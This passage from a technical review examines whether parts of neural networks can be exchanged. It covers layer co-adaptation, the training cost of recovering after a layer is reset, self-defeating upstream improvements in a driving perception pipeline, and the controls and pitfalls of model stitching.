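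Unlike in a swap test, the new upper layers in this experiment are trained to work with the frozen ones. A failure is therefore stronger evidence of dependence than a failed swap, but a success is weaker evidence of replaceability than a successful swap. At n = 7, for example, only the output layer has to be relearned. This is a convex problem, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a bad local solution, and the network should pass almost automatically, even though an output layer taken from another training run could fail completely.

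The drop occurs even though a good partner for the frozen layers exists, namely the original upper layers. *Does Optimal Source Task Performance Imply Optimal Pre-training for a Target Task?* (2021) describes gradient descent as having difficulty rediscovering those weights, or equivalent ones, from a random start. A better optimizer might shrink the drop without any change to the frozen layers.

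#### Later networks

Work on newer networks often leaves out the BnB control, in which layers are transferred back to their own dataset. Fayek, Cavedon and Wu (2018), in *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks*, moved layers between three image datasets in a 40-layer network, and between speech recognition and emotion recognition in two other networks. Layers trained on general photographs transferred better to photographs of house numbers than the other way around. Without the BnB control, a drop in performance after transfer could come from specialization or from broken co-adaptation. They also fine-tuned the copied upper layers instead of training new ones from random weights, which makes co-adaptation less likely to show up.

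Another approach is to reset a single layer of a trained network and measure how much accuracy falls. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) found that when a large network learns an easy task, only a few layers are critical in this sense. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) compared fifty ResNet-50 models trained on the same images and found that the training method strongly influenced which layers were critical. Self-supervised training made early layers more important, while adversarial training tended to do the opposite. The drop that Yosinski and colleagues found may therefore occur at a different position under other training methods. But a reset test measures only whether a network needs a layer, and a layer it needs could still be replaced by any other that does the same job.

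"Co-adaptation" is also used more loosely. *Deep Augmentation* (2023) identifies co-adaptation between layers of BERT, a language model, from the similarity of their activations. Similar activations might only mean that the later layer changes its input little, and they don't show how the network would perform if that layer were replaced.

### The cost of recovery

Yosinski and colleagues measured how well a network eventually performed after retraining. Dependence can also be measured by how much training it takes to restore the score after an exchange. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, did this for networks with one part erased. They wanted to divide a model between several parties so that nobody could run it without the others' consent. Dependence between the parts is desirable for that purpose because it stops one party from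 rebuilding the others' parts with little training.

They trained a network, reset one layer or block to random weights, and retrained. Their measure is

hardness(α) = min over retraining methods of E[ steps to reach level α again / steps to reach level α originally ]

The level α specifies an error rate as a fraction of the way from the untrained network's error to the best error of the original run. If an untrained network gets 99.9% of images wrong and the trained one gets 25% wrong, then α = 0.9 means an error of about 32.5%. The measure can't exceed 1, because it is always possible to train the whole network from scratch.

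The comparison with Yosinski and colleagues uses two of the retraining methods. One trains every layer, and the other trains only the reset part while the surviving layers stay frozen. AlexNet is an eight-layer network much like the one in the earlier experiment. ResNet-50 is a deeper network with skip connections, which carry each block's input past the block and add it to the output. The table gives the range of median drops in performance across the reset parts.

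| Network | Level recovered | All layers learn | Surviving layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 0.39–0.44 | 1.00 |
| AlexNet | 90% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 0.34–0.36 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 90% | 0.04–0.39 | 0.02–0.15 |

A cost of 1.00 means that freezing saved no training steps compared with training from scratch. This was true of AlexNet at both 90% and 100%. But a reset part of ResNet-50 reached 90% in at most 15% of the original steps with everything else frozen. Martic and colleagues suggest that skip connections spread features across the network, so that less depends on any one block.

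The figure of 1.00 for full recovery in ResNet-50 is more likely due to the strict threshold than to strong co-adaptation. The threshold is the best test error at any point of the original run, which a retrained network can miss by a tiny margin. The figure is 1.00 even when only the output layer was reset, where the training problem is convex and co-adaptation shouldn't prevent recovery. The 90% threshold is loose and would hide a drop of several points in accuracy. Levels between the two would have been more informative.

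The amount of retraining needed also depends on what data is available. For an agent that learned Atari games, retraining after a reset of the second or third layer took about 0.70 of the original training. When the agent kept its stored experience from before the reset, it took 0.39. This is a reason for anyone who expects to replace a component to keep records of the data that passed through the interface while the old one was in place.

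#### Recovery with a new partner

Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, measured recovery after actual swaps, in Hanabi. A learner plays with an unfamiliar partner, which stays fixed, and goes on training. Their *adaptation regret* after T episodes is

R_T = T · C* − E[ Σ_t C_t ]

where C_t is the score in episode t and C* is the best achievable score, which they set to 25. The regret is the total number of points lost while the learner adapts.

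The learners included ordinary self-play agents (IQL) and agents trained with Off-Belief Learning (OBL), a method designed to prevent private conventions. All of them needed millions of episodes to adapt to partners trained with a different algorithm or architecture. Careful tuning of settings such as the learning rate and batch size helped, but adaptation still took at least thousands of episodes. In most cases, IQL agents adapted as quickly as OBL agents. With the most diverse set of partners, both started at the same score, but IQL was ahead after 20,000 steps and OBL was ahead after 200,000. Good initial performance with unfamiliar partners therefore does not necessarily mean faster adaptation to them.

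Regret alone can mislead, as Nekoei and colleagues acknowledge, because it combines the starting score with the speed of improvement. Suppose one agent scores 5, 15 and 25 in three successive episodes and another scores 15 every time. Both have a regret of 30, although the first has recovered completely and the second has not improved. Telling them apart requires the whole curve of scores.

Recovery can also be far quicker with another method. In *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022), an agent started with a set of policies and adapted during play to a Hanabi partner from outside that set. Within four games, it scored close to the best that any of those policies achieved with that partner. That is a lower target than 25 points, so four games and millions of episodes aren't directly comparable. Any measured recovery time is an upper bound, since someone may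 find a faster method, and it means little without the target score.

### The interaction contrast

Retraining is expensive, and often only two training runs are available. Four scores are then enough for a simple measure of dependence. Suppose A and B trained together, and A′ and B′ trained together in another run. The *interaction contrast* is

J(A, B) + J(A′, B′) − J(A, B′) − J(A′, B)

If the matched pairs score 85 and 88 and the mixed pairs score 72 and 70, the contrast is 85 + 88 − 72 − 70 = 31. The average contrast over all pairs of runs in a pairing matrix is twice the swap gap.

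Like the swap gap, it cancels out differences in quality if each component adds its own contribution to the score. With contributions of a, b, a′ and b′ points, the contrast is

(a + b) + (a′ + b′) − (a + b′) − (a′ + b) = 0

#### Scale

Components' contributions to quality rarely just add. Suppose one retriever finds the right passage with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, and two generators, given the right passage, answer correctly with the same two probabilities. Neither retriever suits one generator more than the other, and the system's accuracy is the product of the two probabilities. If the two better components form one matched pair and the two worse components form the other, the matched pairs score 0.81 and 0.36 and both mixed pairs score 0.54, so the contrast is 0.81 + 0.36 − 0.54 − 0.54 = 0.09. On a logarithmic scale the contrast is zero, because logarithms turn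 products into sums, so the apparent interaction is only a consequence of how the score is expressed.

Ni and colleagues divide the sum of the two mixed scores by the sum of the two matched scores, and use this ratio to group similar agents. For the scores of 85, 88, 72 and 70, the ratio is 142/173, or 0.82, where 1 would mean no loss. Multiplying every score by a constant would change the contrast but not the ratio. However, adding 100 points to every score would raise the ratio to 0.92 and leave the contrast at 31. The ratio doesn't solve the problem with the retrievers and generators either, since it is 0.92 for components that don't depend on each other at all.

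If A does better with B than with B′, while A′ does better with B′ than with B, that reversal doesn't depend on the scale. This happens when the matched pairs score 85 and 88 and the mixed pairs score 72 and 70. A component that was just weaker would do worse with both partners. Because both matched scores are higher than both mixed scores, any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the contrast positive, although its size will change. The retrievers and generators don't show this reversal, because the good generator is better with either retriever. Reporting all four scores lets readers check for a reversal.

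Even a reversal doesn't prove co-adaptation, because it would also appear if two networks used different coordinates for the same information or if the pairs had specialized in different parts of the task. A conversion layer can test for the difference in coordinates, and scores broken down by type of task can reveal the specialization.

#### Whether joint training caused it

A positive contrast shows that some components suit each other better than others, but not that joint training caused this. For instance, retriever A and generator B may have suited each other even without joint training because they started from models with similar pretraining data.

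The remedy is to compute the same contrast for components that trained separately, with everything else as close as possible: the same starting models, the same data and about the same amount of training. If those pairs have a contrast of 20, joint training can account for only about 11 of the 31 points. If nothing links a particular A to a particular B in the control, the matched and mismatched labels are arbitrary. Swapping them reverses the sign of the contrast, so it averages to zero over the possible labellings. The spread of the individual values shows how large a contrast can arise by chance.

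### Better components, worse systems

Separately trained models can also depend on each other in ways that cause practical problems. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which one model's output feeds another, and looked for *self-defeating improvements*. These occur when an upstream model v is replaced by a version v′ that does better on its own test, but the system performs worse even after the downstream model w is retrained on the output of v′ with the same learning algorithm. This is a stricter condition than failure after an ordinary swap, in which the other models are not retrained.

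They divide the downstream model's excess error into three parts. Write w∘v for w applied to the output of v, and ℓ for the downstream loss:

E[ℓ(w∘v) − ℓ(w\*)] = E[ℓ(w†∘v) − ℓ(w\*)] + E[ℓ(w‡∘v) − ℓ(w†∘v)] + E[ℓ(w∘v) − ℓ(w‡∘v)]

Here w\* is the best possible solution to the downstream task, w† is the best possible downstream model given what v supplies, and w‡ is the best such model of the type the developers can train.

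The first term is the *upstream error*, the loss that no downstream model could avoid. It can rise when the upstream test measures the wrong thing. A model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, which makes it useless to a downstream model that identifies breeds. The second term, the *approximation error*, rises when the improved output needs a more complex downstream model than the developers allow, for example when it requires a curved boundary but they use a linear classifier. The third, the *estimation error*, rises when the downstream model could use the better output but has too few examples to learn how.

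With two upstream models, there is also a *compatibility error*. Suppose u and v make opposite mistakes and the downstream model has learned to cancel them out. Correcting every mistake in u can then make the whole system worse, because the downstream model no longer has u's mistakes to offset v's.

#### Detecting cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues tested this in a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. An upstream model compares images from two cameras and estimates each pixel's disparity, or how far it shifts between the two views. Nearby objects shift more, so disparity gives depth. Separate downstream models use the depth, converted to three-dimensional points, to detect cars and pedestrians.

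The original upstream model, u, was trained to minimize depth error. Its replacement, u′, was trained to minimize disparity error, which the upstream test also measures. On that test, u′ had an average error of 1.21, against 1.28 for u. Wu and colleagues then trained two types of detector on the output of each model. The scores below are average precision for three-dimensional detection, where higher is better. Pedestrians count only if they are within 20 metres of the camera.

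| Detector | Cars, with u | Cars, with u′ | Pedestrians, with u | Pedestrians, with u′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The better upstream model gave worse detection in three of the four cases. In the fourth, Frustum PointNet on pedestrians, 3D precision hardly changed, but precision measured from above fell from 50.49 to 48.29. The tables list one figure per combination, with no spread across seeds, so the drops of about one point for cars could be partly noise.

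Wu and colleagues explain the results for cars and pedestrians differently. The original model's disparity error was 1.32 within 20 metres and about 1.1 beyond, while the new model's was about 1.2 at every distance. Most cars are fairly far away, where the new model is less accurate, so their upstream error rises. Pedestrians within 20 metres should have benefited from the new model. But the pedestrian detectors were trained on people at all distances, and Wu and colleagues think that noisier points from distant people made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like.

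They checked this by training the pedestrian detectors only on people within 20 metres. Then u′ was better than u for both detectors, with 34.20 against 30.53 for Point-RCNN and 46.14 against 44.10 for Frustum PointNet. This supports the explanation, although for Point-RCNN the repaired system was no better than the original system, which scored 34.42.

No training signal passed from the detectors back to the disparity model, so the dependence in this system did not require joint training. It arose because the upstream test averaged over all distances, while each detector depended more on some distances than others. This is closer to specialization than to co-adaptation as defined above. Of the four errors, compatibility error, where one model's mistakes compensate for another's, is the closest to co-adaptation, but Wu and colleagues illustrate it only with constructed examples.

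They suggest tightening the interface between models, for instance by calibrating a classifier's probabilities or standardizing the statistics of a hidden representation. Training upstream models on the downstream loss may also help sometimes, though several downstream tasks can require conflicting changes. Neither calibration nor standardization would have protected the car detectors, because the distant points would still have been less accurate. A contract for this disparity model would have needed a separate error limit for each distance range.

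## Model stitching: joining parts of different networks through a small trained layer

Exchanging parts of separately trained networks usually fails even when both networks have learned much the same thing, because their hidden layers use different formats. In a convolutional network, a common type of image model, each hidden layer consists of channels, and each channel measures one feature at every position in the image. Ordinary training does not fix the order or scale of the channels. Shuffling the channels and rewiring the next layer to match, or doubling one channel and halving the weights applied to it, leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

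Suppose the first half of one network outputs a fur score and then a wheel score, which are (5, 2) for a picture of a cat in a toy car. The second half of another network takes the wheel score first, with fur on a scale ten times as large, so it should receive (2, 50). If someone connects the two halves directly, the second half receives (5, 2) and processes the picture as mostly wheels.

Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari (2021), in *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations*, measured how much accuracy networks lose when their parts are exchanged directly. They trained one image classifier (ResNet-56) on CIFAR-10 and another on STL-10, two photo collections with nine classes in common. They split each network after the second of its three stages into a feature extractor and a task head, connected each extractor to the other network's head, and tested the hybrids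 on the nine shared classes without further training. The hybrids averaged 10.6% accuracy, no better than guessing, while the intact networks reached 85.6% on their own tasks.

Gygli and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. The extractors respond to different image patterns, scale their activations differently, and put equivalent channels in arbitrary orders. A linear layer can correct the order and the scale, but it can't supply a feature that the extractor never detected. *Model stitching* puts such a layer between the two halves to measure how much of the loss comes from differences in order and scale.

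### The procedure

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. In its usual form it has five steps.

1. Take two trained networks and freeze both.
2. Keep the first one up to some layer. This is the *front*, f.
3. Keep the second one after some layer. This is the *end*, g. Call the part that f displaces f\*, so the intact second network is g(f\*(x)).
4. Insert a small *stitching layer*, T, and train only T.
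5. Score the stitched network, g(T(f(x))), on test data and compare it with g(f\*(x)).

The *stitching penalty* is the loss of accuracy against the intact network:

penalty = accuracy of g(f\*(x)) − accuracy of g(T(f(x)))

If the intact network classifies 92% of images correctly and the stitched one 89%, the penalty is 3 points. Some researchers report the ratio instead, which is about 97% here.

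In a convolutional network, the stitching layer T is usually a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the channel values at each position by the same matrix and adds a constant to each output channel. In a Transformer, T does the same to each token's vector. Between two layers of 64 channels, T has 64 × 64 weights and 64 constants, or 4,160 parameters.

### What the stitching layer learns to match

The result of a stitching test depends heavily on the objective used to train the stitching layer T. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) compares four objectives.

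| Objective | What T learns to reproduce | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label matching | The correct answer | Yes |
| Soft label matching | The intact second network's output probabilities | No |
| Direct matching | The hidden state f\*(x) | No |
| Functional latent alignment | f\*(x) and the hidden states of the later layers | No |

Write CE for cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the network gives the target answer a low probability. With y as the correct label, the first three objectives minimize the averages of

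CE(g(T(f(x))), y)

CE(g(T(f(x))), g(f\*(x)))

‖T(f(x)) − f\*(x)‖

Many papers group the two label objectives under the name *task loss matching*. Both require backpropagating through the frozen end network. Direct matching doesn't run the end network, and it has an exact least-squares solution. If the rows of matrix A are the front's hidden states for a set of images, and the rows of B are the hidden states of f\* for the same images, the best linear map is A†B, where A† is the pseudoinverse of A.

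Functional latent alignment, which Athanasiadis and colleagues introduced, falls between these. Let g_l be the part of the end network up to its layer l, with g_0 meaning the stitching point itself. The objective is the average of

Σ_l c_l · ‖g_l(T(f(x))) − g_l(f\*(x))‖ / ‖g_l(f\*(x))‖

where the weights c_l add up to 1 and the sum stops at the last layer before the output. The division keeps layers with large activations from dominating.

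Athanasiadis and colleagues consider label matching too forgiving, because T can exploit irregularities in how the end network makes decisions, and direct matching too strict, because it penalizes errors that would not affect later layers. For example, a hidden state might have two coordinates, where the first is always 10 or −10 and has no effect on the end network's output, while the second is always 0.1 or −0.1 and determines the class. If T can pass on only one of them, dropping the first gives a squared error of 100 and dropping the second gives 0.01, so least squares keeps the first and loses the information about the class.

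### Early successes

According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021), Lenc and Vedaldi's hybrids came close to the original networks' accuracy in many cases. When the cut was in an early layer, this could happen even if the front part had been trained on a different task.

Csiszárik and colleagues then stitched pairs of networks that had the same architecture but different initial weights. They used a ten-layer network and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and Inception V1 to identify 40 attributes of celebrity faces. With soft label matching, accuracy on ResNet-20 was nearly perfect, and even the worst stitches, after its first convolutional layer, kept 80% of the intact network's accuracy. Least squares did clearly worse. Its accuracy collapsed at several layers but held up fairly well at many others.

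Csiszárik and colleagues also found that the matrix T does more than reorder channels. If it only reordered 64 channels, 63 of every 64 entries, or about 98%, would be zero. When they pushed the entries towards zero, the accuracy of direct matching dropped sharply once 80 to 90% were zero. Features in one network therefore tend to correspond to mixtures of features in the other.

In a stitching study published the same year, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak successfully joined even very different architectures, such as a Transformer and a residual network, according to Csiszárik and colleagues. Both groups' results suggested that networks that succeed at a task develop compatible hidden layers. If that were generally true, much of the damage in a raw swap would come from mismatched formats, which a few thousand trained parameters could repair.

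### How much the stitching layer can do by itself

If T were a deep network, a small penalty would be very weak evidence that the two networks are compatible. If the front network were cut so early that the image passed through almost unchanged, T could classify the image itself and then send the end network whatever hidden state leads to that class. Researchers therefore limit T to affine maps and use two controls to check whether this limit is tight enough.

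The first control is an untrained front. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets of ten to eighteen layers to over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and made an untrained copy of each architecture, which scored about 10%. Stitches that included an untrained network scored poorly at most layers, as they should if T can't learn to classify the images by itself. The exceptions were close to the input and the output. An untrained front of only a layer or two barely scrambles the image, and T can undo that. A low penalty near either end of the network is therefore weak evidence unless the untrained control fails at the same place.

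The second control is to stitch a network to itself at the same layer. The identity map is then a perfect T, since it reproduces the original network exactly. If training moves T far from the identity or raises accuracy above the original network's, T is doing more than converting formats.

### Layers that should not match

Hernandez and colleagues also joined layers that do not correspond. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs of their 16 networks, connecting every block of the front's network to every block of the end's network. A layer in the front could replace any layer at the same relative depth or earlier, although they had expected each layer to match only its counterpart and perhaps a neighbour or two. For example, the first three quarters of one network worked when joined to the last three quarters of another, so the hybrid repeated the middle half of the processing. Stitching from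 an early layer to a much later one did not reach high accuracy.

One explanation they offer is that a layer needs to pass on only information about the class, and a late layer still has that. The other, which they call the "hacking" hypothesis, is that T produces hidden states that the end network never normally receives but that happen to lead to the right class. They tested this by measuring how far T's output was from the normal hidden state. For comparison, they trained other stitching layers to match that state directly. If T were hacking, they expected its error to be many orders of magnitude larger than the error of these layers. It was usually larger, but by less than that and not consistently, so they drew no conclusion.

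Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found better evidence for the hacking explanation. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision Transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10. They then tested whether each method could identify a layer as its own best match within a network, and whether it could find the corresponding layer in a network with different initial weights. The table gives the percentage of layers each method identified correctly. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the geometry of two sets of hidden states without running the end network.

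| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Other network, ResNet-18 | Other network, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.11 | 34.81 |

Task loss matching rated a layer as less similar to itself than to some other layer in over a third of ResNet cases and three quarters of Transformer cases. Random guessing would pick the matching layer 12.5% of the time among the eight ResNet blocks and 8.3% of the time among the twelve Transformer blocks.

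Some of these results may be less alarming than they look. Direct matching passes the same-network test almost automatically, because the identity map has zero error. Task loss matching selects the layer with the best score, and the scores are often so close that a tenth of a point can decide the result. But these small margins can't explain why layers far apart in the network score so similarly.

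Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal hidden states from those caused by unrelated images, then ran the detectors on the output of T. With task loss matching, the detectors could almost perfectly separate the output of most stitches from normal states, although the stitched networks were usually highly accurate. This was true even of some layers stitched to themselves, where T had started as the identity. With direct matching, high-scoring stitches produced normal-looking states, and abnormal states appeared only where accuracy was low.

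This matters to anyone who wants to exchange components, because the end network was never trained on such states. Its correct answers on the test images give little reason to expect sensible behaviour elsewhere. In Bagheri's terms, T is sending messages outside the valid set, and the receiver's correct response to them is a coincidence of training.

### Fronts that extract different information

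Balogh and Jelasity trained all their networks on the same task and data. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) asked whether stitching can distinguish networks that have learned entirely different things. They began with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In one dataset, each digit always had its own colour, so a network could classify the images by shape or by colour. They trained one network on images where only shape predicted the label, and others on images where only colour did. Then they used T to connect the early layers of the colour networks to the later layers of the shape network, and trained T on the dataset where both shape and colour predicted the label.

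At every layer tested, the stitched networks were more accurate than the intact shape network. The front layers of one stitched network had been trained only on plain patches of colour, with no digits. On images where the colour and the digit disagree, the intact network would classify by the digit, while this stitched network would presumably use the colour. A test on the original dataset can't reveal this difference.

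A colour front could still pass some traces of shape to the end network by accident. To rule that out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They joined a front trained on plain colours to the end of a network trained on greyscale digits, then trained and tested T on plain colours. The greyscale network scored 99.0% on digits, and the hybrid scored 100% on colours. They also reached 100% without a front, by making one random vector for each of the ten classes, adding noise to create thousands of variants of each, and feeding these to T in place of hidden states.

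Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger networks (ResNet-50), including ones trained on ImageNet. The Stylized network had trained on a version of ImageNet in which texture doesn't predict the class, so it had to rely on shape. Another network had learned to identify ten kinds of bird from spectrograms of their songs. The table gives the percentage of images (or noise samples) classified correctly for each position of the stitch. The last column gives the score they required for success.

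| Front → end | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final classifier | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.39 | 58.61 | 61.53 | 65.31 | 70.43 | 74.34 | 60.18 |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.61 | 11.23 | 17.60 | 30.26 | 45.45 | 49.17 | 76.13 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) → birdsong | 15.40 | 19.00 | 25.00 | 46.20 | 75.60 | 88.40 | 77.98 |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.77 | 4.11 | 96.59 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.13 |

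Each result comes from a single run. The birdsong stitch succeeds only at the final classifier, where success is nearly guaranteed because the end network is down to one linear layer. T followed by that layer is itself a linear classifier, and training T can make it almost any linear classifier on the front's features. The score therefore shows only that ImageNet features separate ten kinds of photo. The noise result is harder to dismiss because the noise stitch succeeds from the third block onwards, with several nonlinear layers after it.

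Smith and colleagues think the stitches work because the hidden states already form well-separated clusters, one for each class, so T only has to map each cluster to a region that the end network assigns to the right class. When they added more noise around the random vectors, so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained T on shifted labels, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitched network matched the original's accuracy at several layers, especially late ones. Since the network was the same on both sides, T must have learned the relabelling, which shows that an affine layer can impose a wrong code as well as translate a private one.

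Many of these experiments train T on a task that the end network never learned. A developer replacing a component would normally keep the task the same, so the noise and birdsong cases are further from practice than the first colour experiment, in which both networks could do the task before stitching.

### A test of shared blind spots

Athanasiadis and colleagues designed a stricter test, based on what each network ignores. Two images are equivalent to the front part of a network if it maps them to the same hidden state, however different they look. If another network also treats such images alike, the two networks share that *invariance*.

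1. For each training image x, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the front's hidden state is nearly the same as for x. Call the result x′. To a person it may look nothing like x.
2. Train T on the x′ images. The targets come from the intact second network, which also receives x′.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If the second network shares the front's invariances, it treats x′ like x, and T learns a useful conversion. Otherwise its output for x′ is unrelated to the picture, T learns to reproduce that output, and the stitched network fails on ordinary images. The method can't work with hard label matching, because the second network has no influence on the true labels used as targets.

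Athanasiadis and colleagues joined the later layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to four sets of early layers, increasingly different from its own. These came from the same network, one with different initial weights, one trained mostly without labels, and one trained on images with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. The last network scored barely above chance on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so it had learned little besides the pixel. The researchers measured how closely each stitched network's predictions agreed with those of the intact ResNet-18.

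With ordinary stitching, all four objectives gave high agreement in the deep layers, even for the front that relied on the pixel. Direct matching did not prevent this error. With the x′ images, agreement for that front fell quickly to chance, and agreement dropped more sharply for fronts that differed more from the end network.

In another experiment, the images contained telltale pixels that neither network had seen in training. Ordinary stitching layers learned to use these pixels under every objective, but the stricter test greatly reduced this reliance. The group also revisited networks that resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause errors. Balogh and Jelasity had earlier found these robust networks compatible with ordinary ones, but the stricter test showed differences that ordinary stitching had missed.

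The test may be too strict for judging replacements, since a component in normal use never receives images built from noise. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true measure of similarity to check against and studied only image classifiers. No objective was best across architectures, and those that produced high agreement tended to let T exploit the unseen pixels.

### From "stitches well" to "interchangeable"

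Someone who concludes from a small stitching penalty that two fronts are interchangeable is relying on a chain of five claims.

1. *T only converts the format.* Hernandez and colleagues' controls support this for the middle layers of small ResNets, where T couldn't rescue an untrained network. But when Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself, T raised its accuracy, and with shifted labels it learned to rename every class.
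2. *The end network receives the kind of hidden state it normally receives.* Balogh and Jelasity's detectors contradict this for most stitches trained on the task loss. The odd pairings that Hernandez and colleagues found are easier to explain if it is false.
3. *A front that supplies such states has extracted the same information as the one it displaced.* The colour fronts in Smith and colleagues' experiments are counterexamples. So is the front that relied on a pixel, which agreed well with the intact network even under direct matching.
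4. *The stitched network will do as well on other inputs that the contract allows.* This fails if a shortcut in the test data, such as a colour for each digit, is missing in use.
5. *One front can therefore take the other's place.* Even if everything else holds, the experiment has shown this only with T in between. Without it, the hybrids that Gygli and colleagues built scored at chance.

A large penalty can also be interpreted in more than one way. Balogh and Jelasity regard a failed stitch as good evidence that two layers are functionally different, because training T on the task loss should find a stitch that works if one exists. Smith and colleagues, who trained each ImageNet stitch for 20 epochs at one learning rate, point out that training may have failed to find a good T. Csiszárik and colleagues found that T sometimes got stuck when it started from random values, but performed consistently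 well when it started from the least-squares solution. A failed stitch is therefore much more informative if T started from the least-squares solution and the experimenters tried several training settings.

### What can still be said for stitching

Part of the dispute is about whether two networks capture the same information, which is what Smith and colleagues want to know. Replaceability depends only on the whole system's score on the stated distribution of tasks. If each digit always appears in its own colour in use, a front that relies on colour is a good substitute. The result shows the risk when developers state the distribution too narrowly or test on only part of it. Limiting T or changing what it matches can reduce other objections.

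#### Stricter stitching layers

An orthogonal map can rotate or reflect hidden states but not stretch them, so T can't amplify a faint signal that the front carries. Csiszárik and colleagues found that in later layers an orthogonal map performed as well as an unrestricted least-squares map. An orthogonal T may still relabel classes, since a rotation can move one cluster to where another belongs. Direct matching prevents this because the target for each image is the hidden state that the second network computes for that image.

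Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, scored by the stitched network's accuracy. To test it, they degraded a layer's hidden states by different amounts and checked whether each similarity measure tracked how much information about the class was lost. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.79 for direct matching and 0.57 for CKA. Direct matching was the best measure or close to it in most of their other comparisons. But it misses some pairs that do work together, as the collapsed layers in Csiszárik and colleagues' experiments show. A low penalty under direct matching is stronger evidence of compatibility than a low penalty under the task loss, but a high penalty is weaker evidence of incompatibility.

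#### A bound from kernel alignment

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, worked out when similar hidden states guarantee a small penalty. They measure similarity by *kernel alignment*. For each network, make a table K whose entry for images x and x′ is the inner product of their hidden states, which is large when the network represents the two images alike. The alignment of two such tables is

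⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / √(⟨K₁, K₁⟩ · ⟨K₂, K₂⟩)

where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. CKA is the version that first subtracts averages. If one network's states are a rotation of the other's, the tables are identical and the alignment is 1. Suppose instead that the first network gives three images three perpendicular vectors of length 1, while the second gives two of them the same vector. Then ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is 3, ⟨K₁, K₁⟩ is 3 and ⟨K₂, K₂⟩ is 5, so the alignment is 3/√15, or about 0.77.

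Insulla and colleagues define the *excess stitching risk* as the expected loss of the stitched network with the best possible T, minus the lowest expected loss that a network of the second type can reach. Kernel alignment bounds this excess if the end network is Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than some constant L times the change in its input. The reason is easy to see for a single image. If T's output is within a distance d of the normal hidden state, the end network's output is within L · d of its normal output:

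‖g(T(f(x))) − g(f\*(x))‖ ≤ L · ‖T(f(x)) − f\*(x)‖

If alignment is high, a linear T can make the distance on the right small. But if L is large, as it may be for an end with many layers, the guarantee can be too loose to be useful. In their analysis, the stitching error for a linear end is equivalent to the ordinary error of a model, which fits the birdsong result at the final classifier.

Under the bound, close alignment implies a small excess risk, but a small excess risk doesn't imply close alignment. Csiszárik and colleagues demonstrated this by stitching a network to itself while penalizing CKA. Accuracy hardly changed, even though CKA between the original and transformed states fell below 0.7. Separately trained ResNets usually reach about 0.92 after stitching. The bound therefore doesn't let us infer similar hidden states from a good stitch, as the early stitching researchers wanted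 to do.

### Replaceable as it stands, or with an adapter

A front that needs a trained T does not meet the definition of replaceability, but it can still be a useful spare part. The practical value of this weaker property, *adapter-dependent* replaceability, depends on how much work each adapter takes and what data it needs.

The stitching layer T belongs to one pair of layers. If a developer has five interchangeable fronts and five ends, and each front already fits one end, the other 20 combinations need 20 stitching layers. A new version of any front makes its adapters out of date. Each adapter also needs training data from the task, and the task loss methods need the end network's gradients, which a supplier may not provide. The adapter becomes another learned component with its own undocumented contract. The same applies to adapters between language models.

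Engineers who stitch networks for performance can ignore most of this, because a stitched system can work well whatever T does. *KLAS* (2026) joins networks to improve the trade-off between accuracy and computing cost, and *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) uses stitches to improve combinations of networks trained on separate data. Balogh and Jelasity note that success in such applications does not have to come from similar hidden states.

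Gygli and colleagues tried to remove the need for adapters by changing how the networks train. Each network kept its own task head, but both feature extractors also had to work with a shared extra head, which either predicted the image's rotation or distinguished the classes that the datasets had in common. They also tried starting both networks from the same initial weights. They then measured accuracy after exchanging extractors and heads, with no stitching layer or further training.

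| Training | Accuracy after the exchange (%) |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10.6 |
| Same initial weights | 25.1 |
| Shared rotation head | 50.1 |
| Shared head for common classes | 65.8 |
| All three | 76.7 |
| No exchange, for comparison | 85.6 |

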